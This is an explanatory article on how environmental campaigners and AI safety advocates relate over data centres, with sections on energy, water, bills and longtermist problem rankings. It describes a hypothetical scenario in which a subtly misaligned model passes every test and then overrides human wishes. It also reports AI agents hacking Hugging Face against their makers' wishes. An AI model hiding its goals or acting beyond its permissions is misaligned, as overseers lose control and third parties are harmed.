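# Environmental advocacy and AI safety: allies or rivals?

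## Two movements with different reasons to worry about AI

Environmental groups and AI safety advocates both want limits on the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Environmental groups campaign on climate, pollution, water or land, while AI safety advocates are mainly concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, such as loss of human control, mass-casualty misuse or extinction. Since late 2025, a fight over data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, has drawn in both movements in the United States and Britain, in legislatures, street protests and elections. Activists and commentators disagree about whether that makes them allies.

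### Data centres, compute, training and inference

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software. Most of the campaigns oppose the largest ones, known as "hyperscale" data centres. AI companies need these for compute, the computing power needed to build or run an AI system.

Companies use compute for training and inference. To train a chatbot that helps students with essays, for example, a company runs thousands of specialised chips on an enormous body of text for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers a little at a time until its output improves. The company then copies the finished model onto computers in many places. Inference is running the model on some of those computers to produce an answer, such as when a student asks why a paragraph is weak. A single answer takes little compute, but a popular chatbot has to answer millions of people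 all day, so the company needs buildings for inference as well as training.

A data centre draws power and makes noise whether it trains AI models or answers users' questions, so the difference hardly matters to its neighbours. It matters a great deal to AI safety advocates, because a model acquires most of its new abilities in training. Andy Masley, a blogger who shares the AI safety movement's fears but spends much of his time rebutting claims about AI's environmental footprint, gives a rough estimate that companies train the most advanced ("frontier") models at perhaps a dozen sites. If that is anywhere near right, most of the data centres that residents fight over would answer questions rather than train the models that AI safety advocates fear most.

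### AI safety advocates

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky began publishing on the catastrophic risks of advanced AI in the early 2000s. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers, have since voiced similar concerns. Many people in the AI safety movement, and much of its early money, came through effective altruism, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The movement also includes policy groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development. That letter inspired the name of PauseAI, a protest group that Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht two months later. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

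Masley groups the dangers into four kinds. People could use powerful AI as a weapon. Society could gradually come under the control of automated processes that nobody understands. A small group could use AI to seize power and keep it. AI systems could develop goals of their own and override ours.

The last of these is the strangest to a newcomer. Suppose a company sets a hundred thousand copies of a new model to work on its research and engineering. The copies work faster than the staff, who within a year are approving work they cannot check. Training has left the model with an aim slightly different from the one its makers intended, but nobody has noticed because it does well on every test. The copies come to run accounts, factories and more data centres. Eventually human wishes conflict with the model's aim, and by then the copies have the means to disregard them. None of this requires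 malice, and Masley compares the position of humans in such a scenario to that of ants on a building site.

Such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Even people who take this possibility seriously disagree about how likely it is. Critics in AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as bias and surveillance, often doubt that AI will ever be capable enough to cause such a catastrophe.

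Some of those who do believe it work for AI companies. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at above 10%. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote the same week that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The organisers of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* collected these remarks for a campaign, so they aren't a representative sample of what AI company staff think. They do show that people with similar fears can differ widely on what to do, since Hubinger was working in the industry and Coxon had left it.

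The same disagreement runs through the movement outside the companies. Its members long preferred what the journalist Alys Key called "an inside game" of technical research and quiet persuasion. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* uses her phrase in its account of Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. About 200 people came, while earlier AI safety protests in the United States had drawn closer to 25. The head organiser, Michaël Trazzi, had chosen a demand that staff and managers at AI companies might accept, rather than trying to attract the largest possible crowd. The demand was for a conditional pause, in which each company would stop if the others did.

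PauseAI wants a halt to the development of what it regards as dangerous frontier models, and it keeps to lawful protest. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had expelled two activists who favoured breaking the law. They founded another group, Stop AI, in 2024. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth company in an attempt to freeze frontier development, Nagle (2026) reported in *Just the Docs*. A pause of this sort would halt the development of more powerful models, whereas a moratorium, in the data centre debate, is a legal halt to approving or constructing data centres.

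### Environmental groups

The environmental movement is older and much larger than the AI safety movement. It includes national organisations with professional staff, such as the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and Earthjustice. It also includes climate protest groups, such as the local group 350 Seattle and the Sunrise Movement, whose members occupied Representative Nancy Pelosi's office in 2018 to demand a Green New Deal. Environmental justice groups campaign against the concentration of pollution in poor communities and communities of colour. Greenpeace USA and Food & Water Watch don't fit neatly into any of these categories because they combine national staff with confrontational tactics.

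Environmental campaigners object mainly to AI's data centres. *Climate Activists Take on a New Foe* (Yoder, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency estimate that a typical AI data centre needs as much electricity as 100,000 households. Utilities and developers are expanding natural gas infrastructure to meet the demand. Campaigners object to the resulting emissions and air pollution, the water that cooling can require, higher electricity bills and the loss of land. In June 2026 more than 520 organisations made these complaints in a letter to Congress, quoted in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They also mentioned lost jobs, social instability and economic concentration, but in the quoted passage they don't mention AI escaping human control.

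Environmental justice groups also complain about procedure. At roundtables described in the National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis* (2026), community representatives recalled learning of projects from permit notices, from rumours, or after a company had started operating. Marquita Bradshaw of the group Sowing Justice began looking into data centres because the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, was worried about supplying them, and found that development was already under way across Tennessee. Common Dreams reported that in the Memphis area, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the Southern Environmental Law Center are suing the AI company xAI over alleged breaches of the Clean Air Act.

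Data centres also became an issue at a useful time for these organisations. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labour and social justice groups, dissolved on 31 December 2025, after a year of wide-ranging attacks on climate policy by the Trump administration. Its campaigns director, Saul Levin, began organising against data centres, and Yoder found many climate activists doing the same. *'A better way to be relevant'* (Colman, 2026) describes the issue as a new rallying cause for the big national groups and a possible source of new funding. Jane Kleeb, who had organised landowners against the Keystone XL oil pipeline, told Colman that it is easier to mobilise people to block something than to build something. The groups' objections can still be sincere, but they also have organisational reasons to keep the argument about AI focused on data centres.

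Environmental groups disagree about the remedy. The Sierra Club, NRDC and the Nature Conservancy did not sign the June letter. The Sierra Club's Jeremy Fisher told Yoder that companies can and should run data centres on renewable energy, and that states and the federal government need to protect the public from a "speculative rush" to build. NRDC takes a similar position. In its *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, a staff member welcomes community opposition as pressure on lawmakers while working on policies for "responsible load growth", which assume that some growth will go ahead. Climate Power, an advocacy group close to the Democrats, left the choice open, advising the party in August 2026 that candidates could debate enforced guardrails or a temporary moratorium (Axios, *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash*, 2026).

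Food & Water Watch, which organised the letter, wants all approvals and construction of hyperscale data centres to stop. Thomas Meyer, its organising projects director, does not accept that clean power solves the problem. Meyer cites an Oregon solar farm for which Amazon outbid a local utility. The electricity is clean, but other customers who would have used it must now find theirs elsewhere. By that reasoning, a company's promise to buy renewable energy does little to solve the problem unless the company adds new supply.

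Environmental groups are the best-organised opponents of data centres, but many opponents do not belong to one. When hundreds of residents crowded a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025, one organiser said they ranged from goths in black to grandmothers with walkers, and called the opposition "not political".

### One target, several goals

The two movements can oppose the same AI projects for different reasons, so a settlement that satisfies one might do little for the other. If an AI company agreed to train its next model in an empty stretch of desert, using new solar power and almost no water, it would meet most of the Sierra Club's conditions. An advocate of a pause would have gained nothing, because the model would be just as powerful. If governments instead banned the training of anything more capable than today's systems but let companies build as many data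 centres as they liked to run the existing ones, PauseAI would have most of what it wants. The residents of Howell Township could still end up with a billion-dollar data centre near their homes.

Three relations between the movements are possible. The first is an alliance, in which they act jointly and agree on demands. On 20 October 2026 a new organisation, Irreplaceable, held a national walkout under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". Its eighteen listed partners included the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch as well as Stop the AI Race. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that Irreplaceable's founders include climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions, and that rallies took place across 50 cities and campuses. Only about two dozen people stood outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water.

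It is less clear how much the partners have agreed on. Irreplaceable asks for "a say", "a stake" and "a slowdown", and defines the slowdown as preventing AI systems that pose existential risks "to humans and the planet". That wording can accommodate both movements, but the details are not yet settled. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* schedules talks for 2027 on a shared federal agenda, with climate organisations among the participants.

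Allies do not have to think alike. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) offers the American nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s as a model. The campaign brought together radical pacifists, retired admirals, labour unions and advocates of a balanced budget, and in June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York to support it. Supporters had widely different motives but shared one definite demand, drafted by the defense analyst Randall Forsberg, that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and their delivery vehicles. "Freeze AI" is not yet as definite, because a supporter may mean a halt to training, a halt to construction, or both.

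The second relation is parallel action, in which groups press the same target without coordinating. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reported that hundreds of people marched with PauseAI UK in London in late November 2026 to ask for a pause in advanced AI. Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds joined a London march by Pull the Plug, carrying giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Murden (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites supporters to join a climate bloc and gives surveillance, misinformation, environmental damage and the spread of data centres as reasons to march, but does not mention extinction among them. The two groups had organised a march together that February, so parallel action can follow an alliance as well as lead to one.

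People may also barely notice that groups are acting in parallel, because the groups use different institutions. Common Dreams' *Coalition of 115 Groups Calls for Immediate Data Center Moratorium* (2026) covers a campaign to halt data centres on American public lands, which cites legal, environmental and Tribal concerns. The 115 groups made their call in the same month that the nonprofits' lawsuit against the AI companies became public, and either effort could succeed or fail without the other.

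Rivalry, the third relation, covers both opposed demands and competition for attention, money or political credit. Competition is harder to detect than open opposition, because the competitors may never criticise each other. Masley imagines an election in which one candidate wants strict regulation of AI models and the other wants to ban data centres. Masley suspects voters would see the second candidate as tougher, and that a politician who had backed a moratorium could then claim to have dealt with AI, making a bill on frontier models look unnecessary. Masley presents this as a worry, not a finding, and accepts that the public might get both measures. On present evidence, the movements look less likely to compete for money, since PauseAI depends heavily on the Future of Life Institute while the environmental groups look to progressive donors. They look more likely to compete for legislators'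 time, because both want it from the same people.

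## Whether AI is dangerous because it works or because it does not

The division between the two movements predates the fight over data centres and began as a disagreement about AI's capabilities. AI safety advocates fear AI because they expect it to become extremely capable. Some of the best-known early critics of its environmental impact thought it was much less capable than it looked, which made the energy it used seem wasted to them.

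### From an energy estimate to "stochastic parrots"

In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst published *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, on the money and energy needed to build language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Their most striking estimate was 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. *MIT Technology Review* reported that training a single AI model could emit as much carbon as five cars in their lifetimes.

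The figure was an estimate for a search in which Google tried thousands of candidate designs for a translation model, not for an ordinary training run, and it was far too high. Strubell and colleagues assumed that Google had tested every candidate at full size, but Google had run the search on a small version of the task. They also assumed less efficient chips and a less efficient data centre than Google's. Masley recounts that a later paper put the combined error at about 90-fold, which reduces the estimate from 284 tonnes to about three. Vega (2026), in *Rethinking AI in the age of climate collapse*, still gives more than 280 tonnes as the possible emissions from training a single large language model.

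Many readers came across the estimate in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by University of Washington linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Masley calls it the most cited AI ethics paper of its era. On 2 December 2020, Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, announced that Google had fired her after a dispute over the paper. Web searches for "large language models" rose sharply the following week, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021).

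Bender and colleagues note that the computation used for the largest AI models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, and argue that the people who suffer most from climate change benefit least from these models. They ask whether it is fair for residents of the Maldives, or Sudanese families hit by floods, to bear the environmental harm of English-language models when nobody makes comparable ones in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They also criticize the training data, because text from the internet over-represents young people, rich countries and dominant opinions. A company that collects more text than it can document will not know which prejudices its model has picked up.

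Bender and colleagues also argue that language models have no access to meaning. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. A model's training data contains only the forms, so the model can learn which words tend to follow which without access to what they are about. Models of the time did well on tests of understanding, but researchers showed that they relied on accidental clues in the questions. People see the output as coherent because they are used to finding a speaker's intention behind words, and they supply one even when there is no speaker. Bender and colleagues therefore call such a model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches words together by probability "without any reference to meaning".

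People can do harm when they assume that a language model understands the text it produces. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues recommend that researchers first weigh environmental impact and financial cost, document their data, and look for approaches that do not depend on ever larger models. Their doubts about whether models understand language strengthen the environmental case, because if a larger model is only more fluent, its extra emissions bring very little benefit.

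The correction to Strubell's estimate removes the paper's most dramatic number but doesn't settle who bears the environmental harm. Bender and colleagues also anticipated that answering users could eventually take more energy than training. Masley further objects that a model's training emissions mean little until they are divided by the number of people who use it, just as nobody can judge a soft drink factory's emissions without knowing how many cans it sells. That is a reasonable way to judge waste, but it doesn't show whether the people who use the model are the ones who bear the harm.

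### What later models changed

The models that Bender and colleagues discussed, such as OpenAI's GPT-3, were mostly good at producing plausible text. Their successors can do much more. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation with roots in effective altruism, summarises the change in *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. In under five years, language models went from barely stringing sentences together to outscoring PhD holders on science questions, beating almost all human experts in coding competitions and winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models have become stronger since those results.

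A reader's generosity cannot explain why a model's program runs or its proof is valid, because neither depends on what the reader imagines about the author. Part of the parrot argument still holds, because Bender and colleagues tie language to communicative intent, and no exam score can show that a model intends anything. But the AI safety argument depends on what models can do, not on whether they understand or intend anything in that sense.

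In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. An AI safety advocate sees a capable system doing something its makers did not want. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes a corporate security failure that OpenAI could pass off as a quirk of "autonomous" software. Both descriptions can be true, and both imply that the system can do more than produce fluent text.

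Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact, and LaCroix, of Durham University, have better grounds for doubting what companies gain from models than for doubting what models can do. They cite research in which employees with AI tools worked longer hours without producing more, and a study in which programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster but took 19% longer. The programming study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones, but it does show that people can misjudge how much a tool is helping them.

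The evidence of 2026 supports the AI safety advocates' claim that the models are highly capable and improving fast, but it does not show that AI will outgrow human control. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task, does not exist, and Luccioni and LaCroix think it may never exist. 80,000 Hours reports that experts give a 40–60% chance that the basic argument for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI research, is broadly correct.

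### The charge of distraction

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of the three leading AI companies signed it too. Many people in AI ethics found their support suspicious, and Luccioni and LaCroix set out the complaint in full.

Some critics argue that warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises its power, and so helps companies attract investment. They say the warnings also draw public debate towards a machine that nobody has built and away from the electricity, water, labour and copyrighted work that companies are using now. Rules written for that machine, such as licences and expensive compliance procedures, may then protect the largest companies from smaller competitors. The critics also object to talk of "AI" as one creature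 with a will of its own, because it hides the people who decide what to build. Luccioni and LaCroix extend the criticism to protesters, whose posters show killer robots as well as statistics about water. They think such protests can unintentionally spread the companies' hype.

AI safety advocates reply that the companies did not invent the fear. Yudkowsky was writing about it years before any of today's leading AI companies existed, and 80,000 Hours was warning of existential risks from AI in 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT. A claim can also be true even if a company profits from it. The advocates' most ambitious demand, a halt to frontier development, would cost the companies a great deal, and the warnings have led to lawsuits and resignations, which would be unusual for marketing. 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 people work on the alignment and control of AI, far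 too few to have depleted the environmental movement.

This reply works well against the suggestion that the fear is insincere, but less well against the claim about effects, since a sincere warning can still help a company raise money. Luccioni and LaCroix accept that the effect of regulation depends on the details. Experiments can test whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms, and researchers have run some. Luccioni and LaCroix argue instead from headlines and from the sociology of moral panics.

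Some failures fit both sets of concerns. In July 2025 engineers at xAI told its chatbot, Grok, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims and to match the tone of its users. Within days Grok was praising Hitler. Bender and colleagues had warned in 2021 that language models would reproduce abusive views from their training data. 80,000 Hours cites the episode to show that developers cannot reliably specify how a model will behave, which is a central worry in AI safety.

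### Two meanings of extinction

The most direct environmental version of the distraction charge comes from Chile. *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Lehuedé, 2024) draws on interviews with members of two groups in March and April 2022 and on the groups' protest material. Residents of Cerrillos, a working-class district of Santiago, formed one of the groups, MOSACAT, in 2019 to oppose a Google data centre. They had read in Google's environmental report that the company planned to use 169 litres of water a second during a drought, which is about 14.6 million litres a day, or roughly 180 litres for each of the district's 80,000 residents.

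The other group was the Council of Atacameño Peoples, which represents eighteen Indigenous Lickan Antay communities in the Atacama Desert. Companies there extract lithium for batteries by pumping up brine and leaving it to evaporate. At the United Nations climate conference in 2019, one of the Council's leaders said that mining had brought its people "close to extinction". Lehuedé points out that AI experts only later began to use "extinction" for their own hypothetical scenarios. He argues that "rogue AI" has taken attention from communities in concrete danger, and that in the debate, some people's survival is treated as more important than others'.

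The interviews support the second half of that argument better than the first. The people interviewed feared for their water and their way of life, and could not get anyone to measure how much groundwater was left, but the interviews don't show that AI safety advocates had drawn attention away from them. Lehuedé says AI was not central to either group's activism, and he finished the interviews before ChatGPT appeared. He also notes that electric vehicles account for most of the demand for lithium, so the Council's dispute is with the green energy transition as much as with the AI industry.

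MOSACAT's members had their own doubts about abstract dangers. When Lehuedé asked about joining forces with digital rights groups, one replied that such issues could seem like seeing ghosts where there are none, whereas everyone understands what it means to be unable to flush the toilet. Superintelligence would probably have seemed no more real in Cerrillos than online privacy did.

American trade unionists also prefer to focus on dangers they can already see. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, while presenting a bill to halt data centre construction, said that AI could affect "even our very survival as human beings on this planet". Brian Merchant, who writes a newsletter about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's comments about existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". He explained that many in the labour movement see AI less as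 something new than as the latest form of automation and surveillance. This is one journalist's impression, not a survey, but it identifies a practical difficulty for coalitions, since a speech that reassures AI safety advocates can make other members wonder whether the speaker has believed the AI companies' publicity.

### Why effective altruists ranked climate change below AI

Climate campaigners have had their own grievance, because effective altruists spent years advising people to work on other problems. 80,000 Hours ranks the world's problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easily more work could make progress on them, to find where one additional person would do the most good. A very serious problem can therefore rank low if many people already work on it, since the 100,000th person usually adds less than the 100th.

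In October 2024, 80,000 Hours moved climate change out of its top category and placed it beside global health, under "other pressing problems". *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024) gives the reasons. Annual climate finance had almost doubled in a few years, from $640 billion to $1.265 trillion, and the warming expected by 2100 under existing policies had fallen from about 3.9°C in 2014 to about 2.7°C in 2024. 80,000 Hours still expected climate change to cause millions of deaths and wanted more money to go to climate work.

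AI ranks higher mainly because 80,000 Hours gives so much weight to extinction. It compares a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. The second is only slightly worse for people alive today, but if civilisation could recover from the first, the second also prevents all later generations from existing. This concern for the distant future is known as longtermism. 80,000 Hours' *Climate change* judges climate change hundreds of times less likely to cause extinction directly than dangers such as catastrophic pandemics. Even after allowing for indirect effects, such as wars, it considers climate change more than ten times less likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or pandemics.

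Climate advocates objected to the reasoning as well as the ranking. Rupert Read, a philosopher and co-director of the Climate Majority Project, wrote in *Earth vs. Futurism* (Resilience, 2022) that longtermism diverts attention from an emergency already under way to "far more speculative scenarios". He found it sinister to treat the death of 99% of humanity as a setback, and argued that longtermists' enthusiasm for growth would speed up climate breakdown.

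Torres (2022), in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change*, accused 80,000 Hours and others of painting a "rosy picture" of the crisis. A reader objected below the article that 80,000 Hours had said climate change could destabilise society and put millions of people into poverty. Torres had a stronger case against the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. *Longtermists are an existential risk* (2022) reproduces a passage in which Torres quotes MacAskill's guess that farming would survive even 15°C of warming, because the heat would not reach lethal limits for crops in most regions. Another reader pointed out that maize and rice plants can survive but produce almost no grain if temperatures pass about 30–34°C while they are flowering. 80,000 Hours is more pessimistic than MacAskill on this point, and expects that warming of more than 10°C would destroy agriculture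 in India.

Some effective altruists objected too. *Does climate change deserve more attention within EA* put the chance of more than 4.5°C of warming at 17%, even if first-order warming stayed within 2°C. Such extremes are less likely in newer projections. An objection in a forum reply to the *Climate change problem profile* is harder to answer. The commenter wrote that hardly any serious researcher thinks climate change will kill everyone directly, so the argument depends on the indirect risks. Those risks are also the hardest to estimate, and 80,000 Hours describes its advice on them as a guess.

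In its more recent guide, 80,000 Hours compares $1.6 trillion of climate finance with probably less than $10 billion for preventing the worst pandemics, a ratio of more than 160 to one. But climate finance includes commercial investment, such as a company's spending on a wind farm it expects to profit from. Philanthropy alone provides $6–10 billion for climate and $1 billion for pandemics, so climate change is still the less neglected problem, but by a factor of six to ten.

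### The promise that AI will fix the climate

Some people also believe that advanced AI would make climate change much easier to solve. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which AI systems take over most scientific research and make a century of technological progress in less than a decade. One result would be "far cheaper green energy". Anyone who expects this has a further reason to put AI first, since an AI catastrophe would leave few people to benefit from clean power, while a good outcome would help the climate.

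Technology company leaders use a similar argument to defend what they are doing now. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2026 that the world would "use a lot more fossil fuel" in four or five years. He advised people who want a sustainable future to "lean into AI".

Luccioni and LaCroix reply that this confuses two kinds of software. The programs most useful for climate modelling, materials science and monitoring wildlife are mainly small predictive models. The large language models behind the construction boom use orders of magnitude more energy and have shown little value for the climate so far. Vega accepts that AI can help detect deforestation and balance electricity grids, but warns against treating a social and political problem as merely one of optimisation.

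The reply is strong against Huang, who offers a possible future benefit as a reason to accept definite emissions today. It is weaker against 80,000 Hours, whose claim concerns future systems that could do research in any field. Cheaper technology has already helped a great deal. The price of lithium-ion batteries has fallen by 97% in thirty years, and the price of solar panels has fallen even further. But someone still has to build the power lines, and governments have to permit them.

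Abundance might also harm the environment. The same 80,000 Hours guide describes an "industrial explosion" in which robots build more robots until they run short of energy, and their population could reach 100 trillion if they used 5% of solar energy. Most environmentalists would not regard that as a solution. An AI safety advocate who expects AI to provide cheap energy can still oppose Huang's timetable, because the benefit depends on keeping control of the systems that provide it.

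### Environmental objections if AI works

The environmental case against AI holds even if AI works, and is in some ways stronger if it does, because people use useful products more. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that replacing Google's 13.7 billion daily searches with searches by AI agents would take 200 gigawatts of power, almost half the average load on the US grid. This implies about 350 watt-hours per search, which assumes that agents do a lot of work for each question, so the estimate is better read as a warning than as a forecast.

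AI's usefulness weakens one environmental complaint, that the energy is wasted. Masley thinks many people on the left have let a justified distrust of technology billionaires turn into a belief that their products are worthless. Campaigners who rely on that belief will find their case harder to make with each new model. Better models are less of a threat to arguments about who benefits from AI and who is harmed by it, which Bender and colleagues also made.

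MOSACAT could campaign against Google's data centre in Cerrillos over its water use without having to show that the company's technology was useless. Many people in the district, especially the young, were proud that such a famous company had chosen it. In a non-binding local vote, 49% of residents rejected the data centre and 38% approved it. Google later committed to cooling its servers without water.

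## What data centres use, and which environmental claims hold up

MOSACAT based its campaign in Cerrillos on a figure that Google had published. Campaigners elsewhere have often had to rely on estimates, some careful and others wrong by a large factor.

### Electricity and emissions

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres consumed 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill. Total consumption grew 17% that year, and consumption by AI-focused data centres grew 50%.

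In April 2026 the IEA expected data centres' total electricity use to reach 950 TWh in 2030, and consumption by AI-focused data centres to triple by then. By November its projection for the 2030 total was roughly 1,000 TWh, assuming governments carry out their stated policies, as Euronews reported in *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

The world used 28,200 TWh of electricity in 2025 and will use about 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Data centres would therefore use a small but growing share of the world's electricity, rising from 1.7% to about 3%, and account for roughly a tenth of the growth in total use.

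Their share of carbon dioxide emissions is smaller still. In April 2025 the IEA estimated that they emit 180 million tonnes a year, out of 41.6 billion tonnes worldwide, and expected 300 million tonnes by 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). It now expects their emissions to rise by 70% by 2030, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). If the starting point is still about 180 million tonnes, they would reach about 300 million tonnes five years earlier than the IEA had expected, which would still be less than 1% of today's global emissions.

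Data centres put a much heavier load on the grid in the places where companies build them. They take around 20% of metered electricity in Ireland and 25% in Virginia, according to IEA figures cited in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025). The IEA expects them to account for nearly half of the growth in US electricity use by 2030. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain uses at its peak, according to Eastmoney's account of the agency's November outlook, *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Developers will not complete every project they have announced, but grid operators have to plan before they know which will go ahead.

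### One prompt, one user and one campus

Many people have heard that using a chatbot is bad for the climate, and many others that a prompt uses almost no energy. A rough calculation shows how a prompt can use very little while a data centre uses as much as a city.

The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Google alone handles about 5 trillion searches a year, which works out to at most 0.8 watt-hours per query, about what a 10-watt light bulb uses in five minutes. Someone who sends 100 such queries every day would use at most 29 kilowatt-hours in a year, compared with around 10,000 for an average American household.

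A one-gigawatt campus running at full power for a year would use 8.76 TWh, as much as about 880,000 of those households. That is nearly 2% of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. If a gas plant supplied the electricity, at roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the emissions would be about 3.5 million tonnes.

| Use | Assumption | Electricity (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| One simple text prompt | At most 0.8 watt-hours | 0.0008 |
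| Heavy chatbot user, one year | 100 simple prompts a day | 29 |
| Heavy user of AI agents, one year | 10 tasks a day, each using 1,000 times as much as a simple prompt | 2,900 |
| American household, one year | Rounded average | 10,000 |
| One-gigawatt campus, one year | Full power throughout | 8,760,000,000 |

A campus of that size could serve 300 million heavy chatbot users if it only answered simple prompts. Each user would add less than 1% to a household's electricity use, but the entire load would fall on one local grid, even if the users were spread around the world. Companies are also planning much larger sites. According to the IEA (2025), the biggest data centre under construction in 2025 would use as much electricity as 2 million households, and the biggest announced would use the equivalent of 5 million.

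Simple prompts are also a shrinking part of the work. The IEA says that generating video, long chains of reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than generating simple text. At the upper end of that range, ten agent tasks a day would use almost a third as much electricity as a household, and 3 million people doing this would use the campus's full electricity capacity. The per-prompt figure also leaves out training and equipment manufacturing. Tubaro cites research finding that running one image- or text-generating service for a year required as much metal and mineral material as 5,659 smartphones, nearly all of it for users' devices and web servers.

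Masley compares skipping a prompt to help the climate to stopping the microwave a few seconds early. The comparison is fair for an ordinary text prompt, but a Virginia resident can't use it to judge whether the local grid can cope with another data centre campus.

### Gas turbines and electricity bills

The claim that data centres are increasing the use of fossil fuels is well supported, at least in the United States and China. According to IEA projections that Kitson reports, by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres, and coal nearly half for Chinese AI data centres. In the European Union, renewable sources will supply about 70%. The same model running on the same chips can therefore have very different emissions depending on where it runs.

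American developers who cannot get a grid connection quickly are also planning their own gas plants. The IEA used satellite images to track these projects and found that about a fifth had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, so a campus that needs one gigawatt has to install 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts.

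xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis is the best-known example. The company set up gas turbines there to get power sooner. The neighbours' basic complaint does not depend on how the Clean Air Act lawsuit against xAI ends. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and on-site turbines emit them close to the people who live beside the data centre.

It is harder to tell how much data centres add to household bills. OK Energy Today's *Coalition demands nationwide moratorium on data centers* reports that energy prices rose by an average of 13% across much of the United States as utilities tried to meet growing demand. Data centres are only one cause of that rise. The IEA also points to inflation after Covid-19, the energy crisis of 2022 and the conflict in the Middle East.

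The agency also explains why a new data centre can raise or lower electricity prices. A region with spare power stations can spread their fixed costs over more sales, which can lower prices. A region with little spare capacity has to pay for new plants and lines. Data centres make the second outcome more likely because they can be built faster than power stations, and because developers often ask for a bigger connection than they use at first. If the expected demand never arrives, other customers may have to pay for the equipment.

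There is good evidence that other customers have already paid more because of data centres in one large region. The PJM electricity market serves about 67 million people, from New Jersey to Illinois. Its independent monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated in 2025 that existing and forecast data centre demand had added $9.3 billion to the price of guaranteed generating capacity for one year. That is about $140 a person, although businesses pay part of it. The cost to households depends partly on policy, because regulators can charge data centres for the upgrades they require.

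### Why water depends on the place

Water is one of the objections opponents raise most often in polls, and the one for which national or global totals are least useful. Data centres use water directly when they evaporate it for cooling, and indirectly when power stations use it to generate their electricity. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (Farid, Towkee and Nasreen, 2026) cites an estimate that American data centres used as much as 513 million cubic metres in 2018, about three quarters of it at power stations. It also cites a projection that they could consume up to 280 billion litres a year by 2028, a little over two litres a day for each American.

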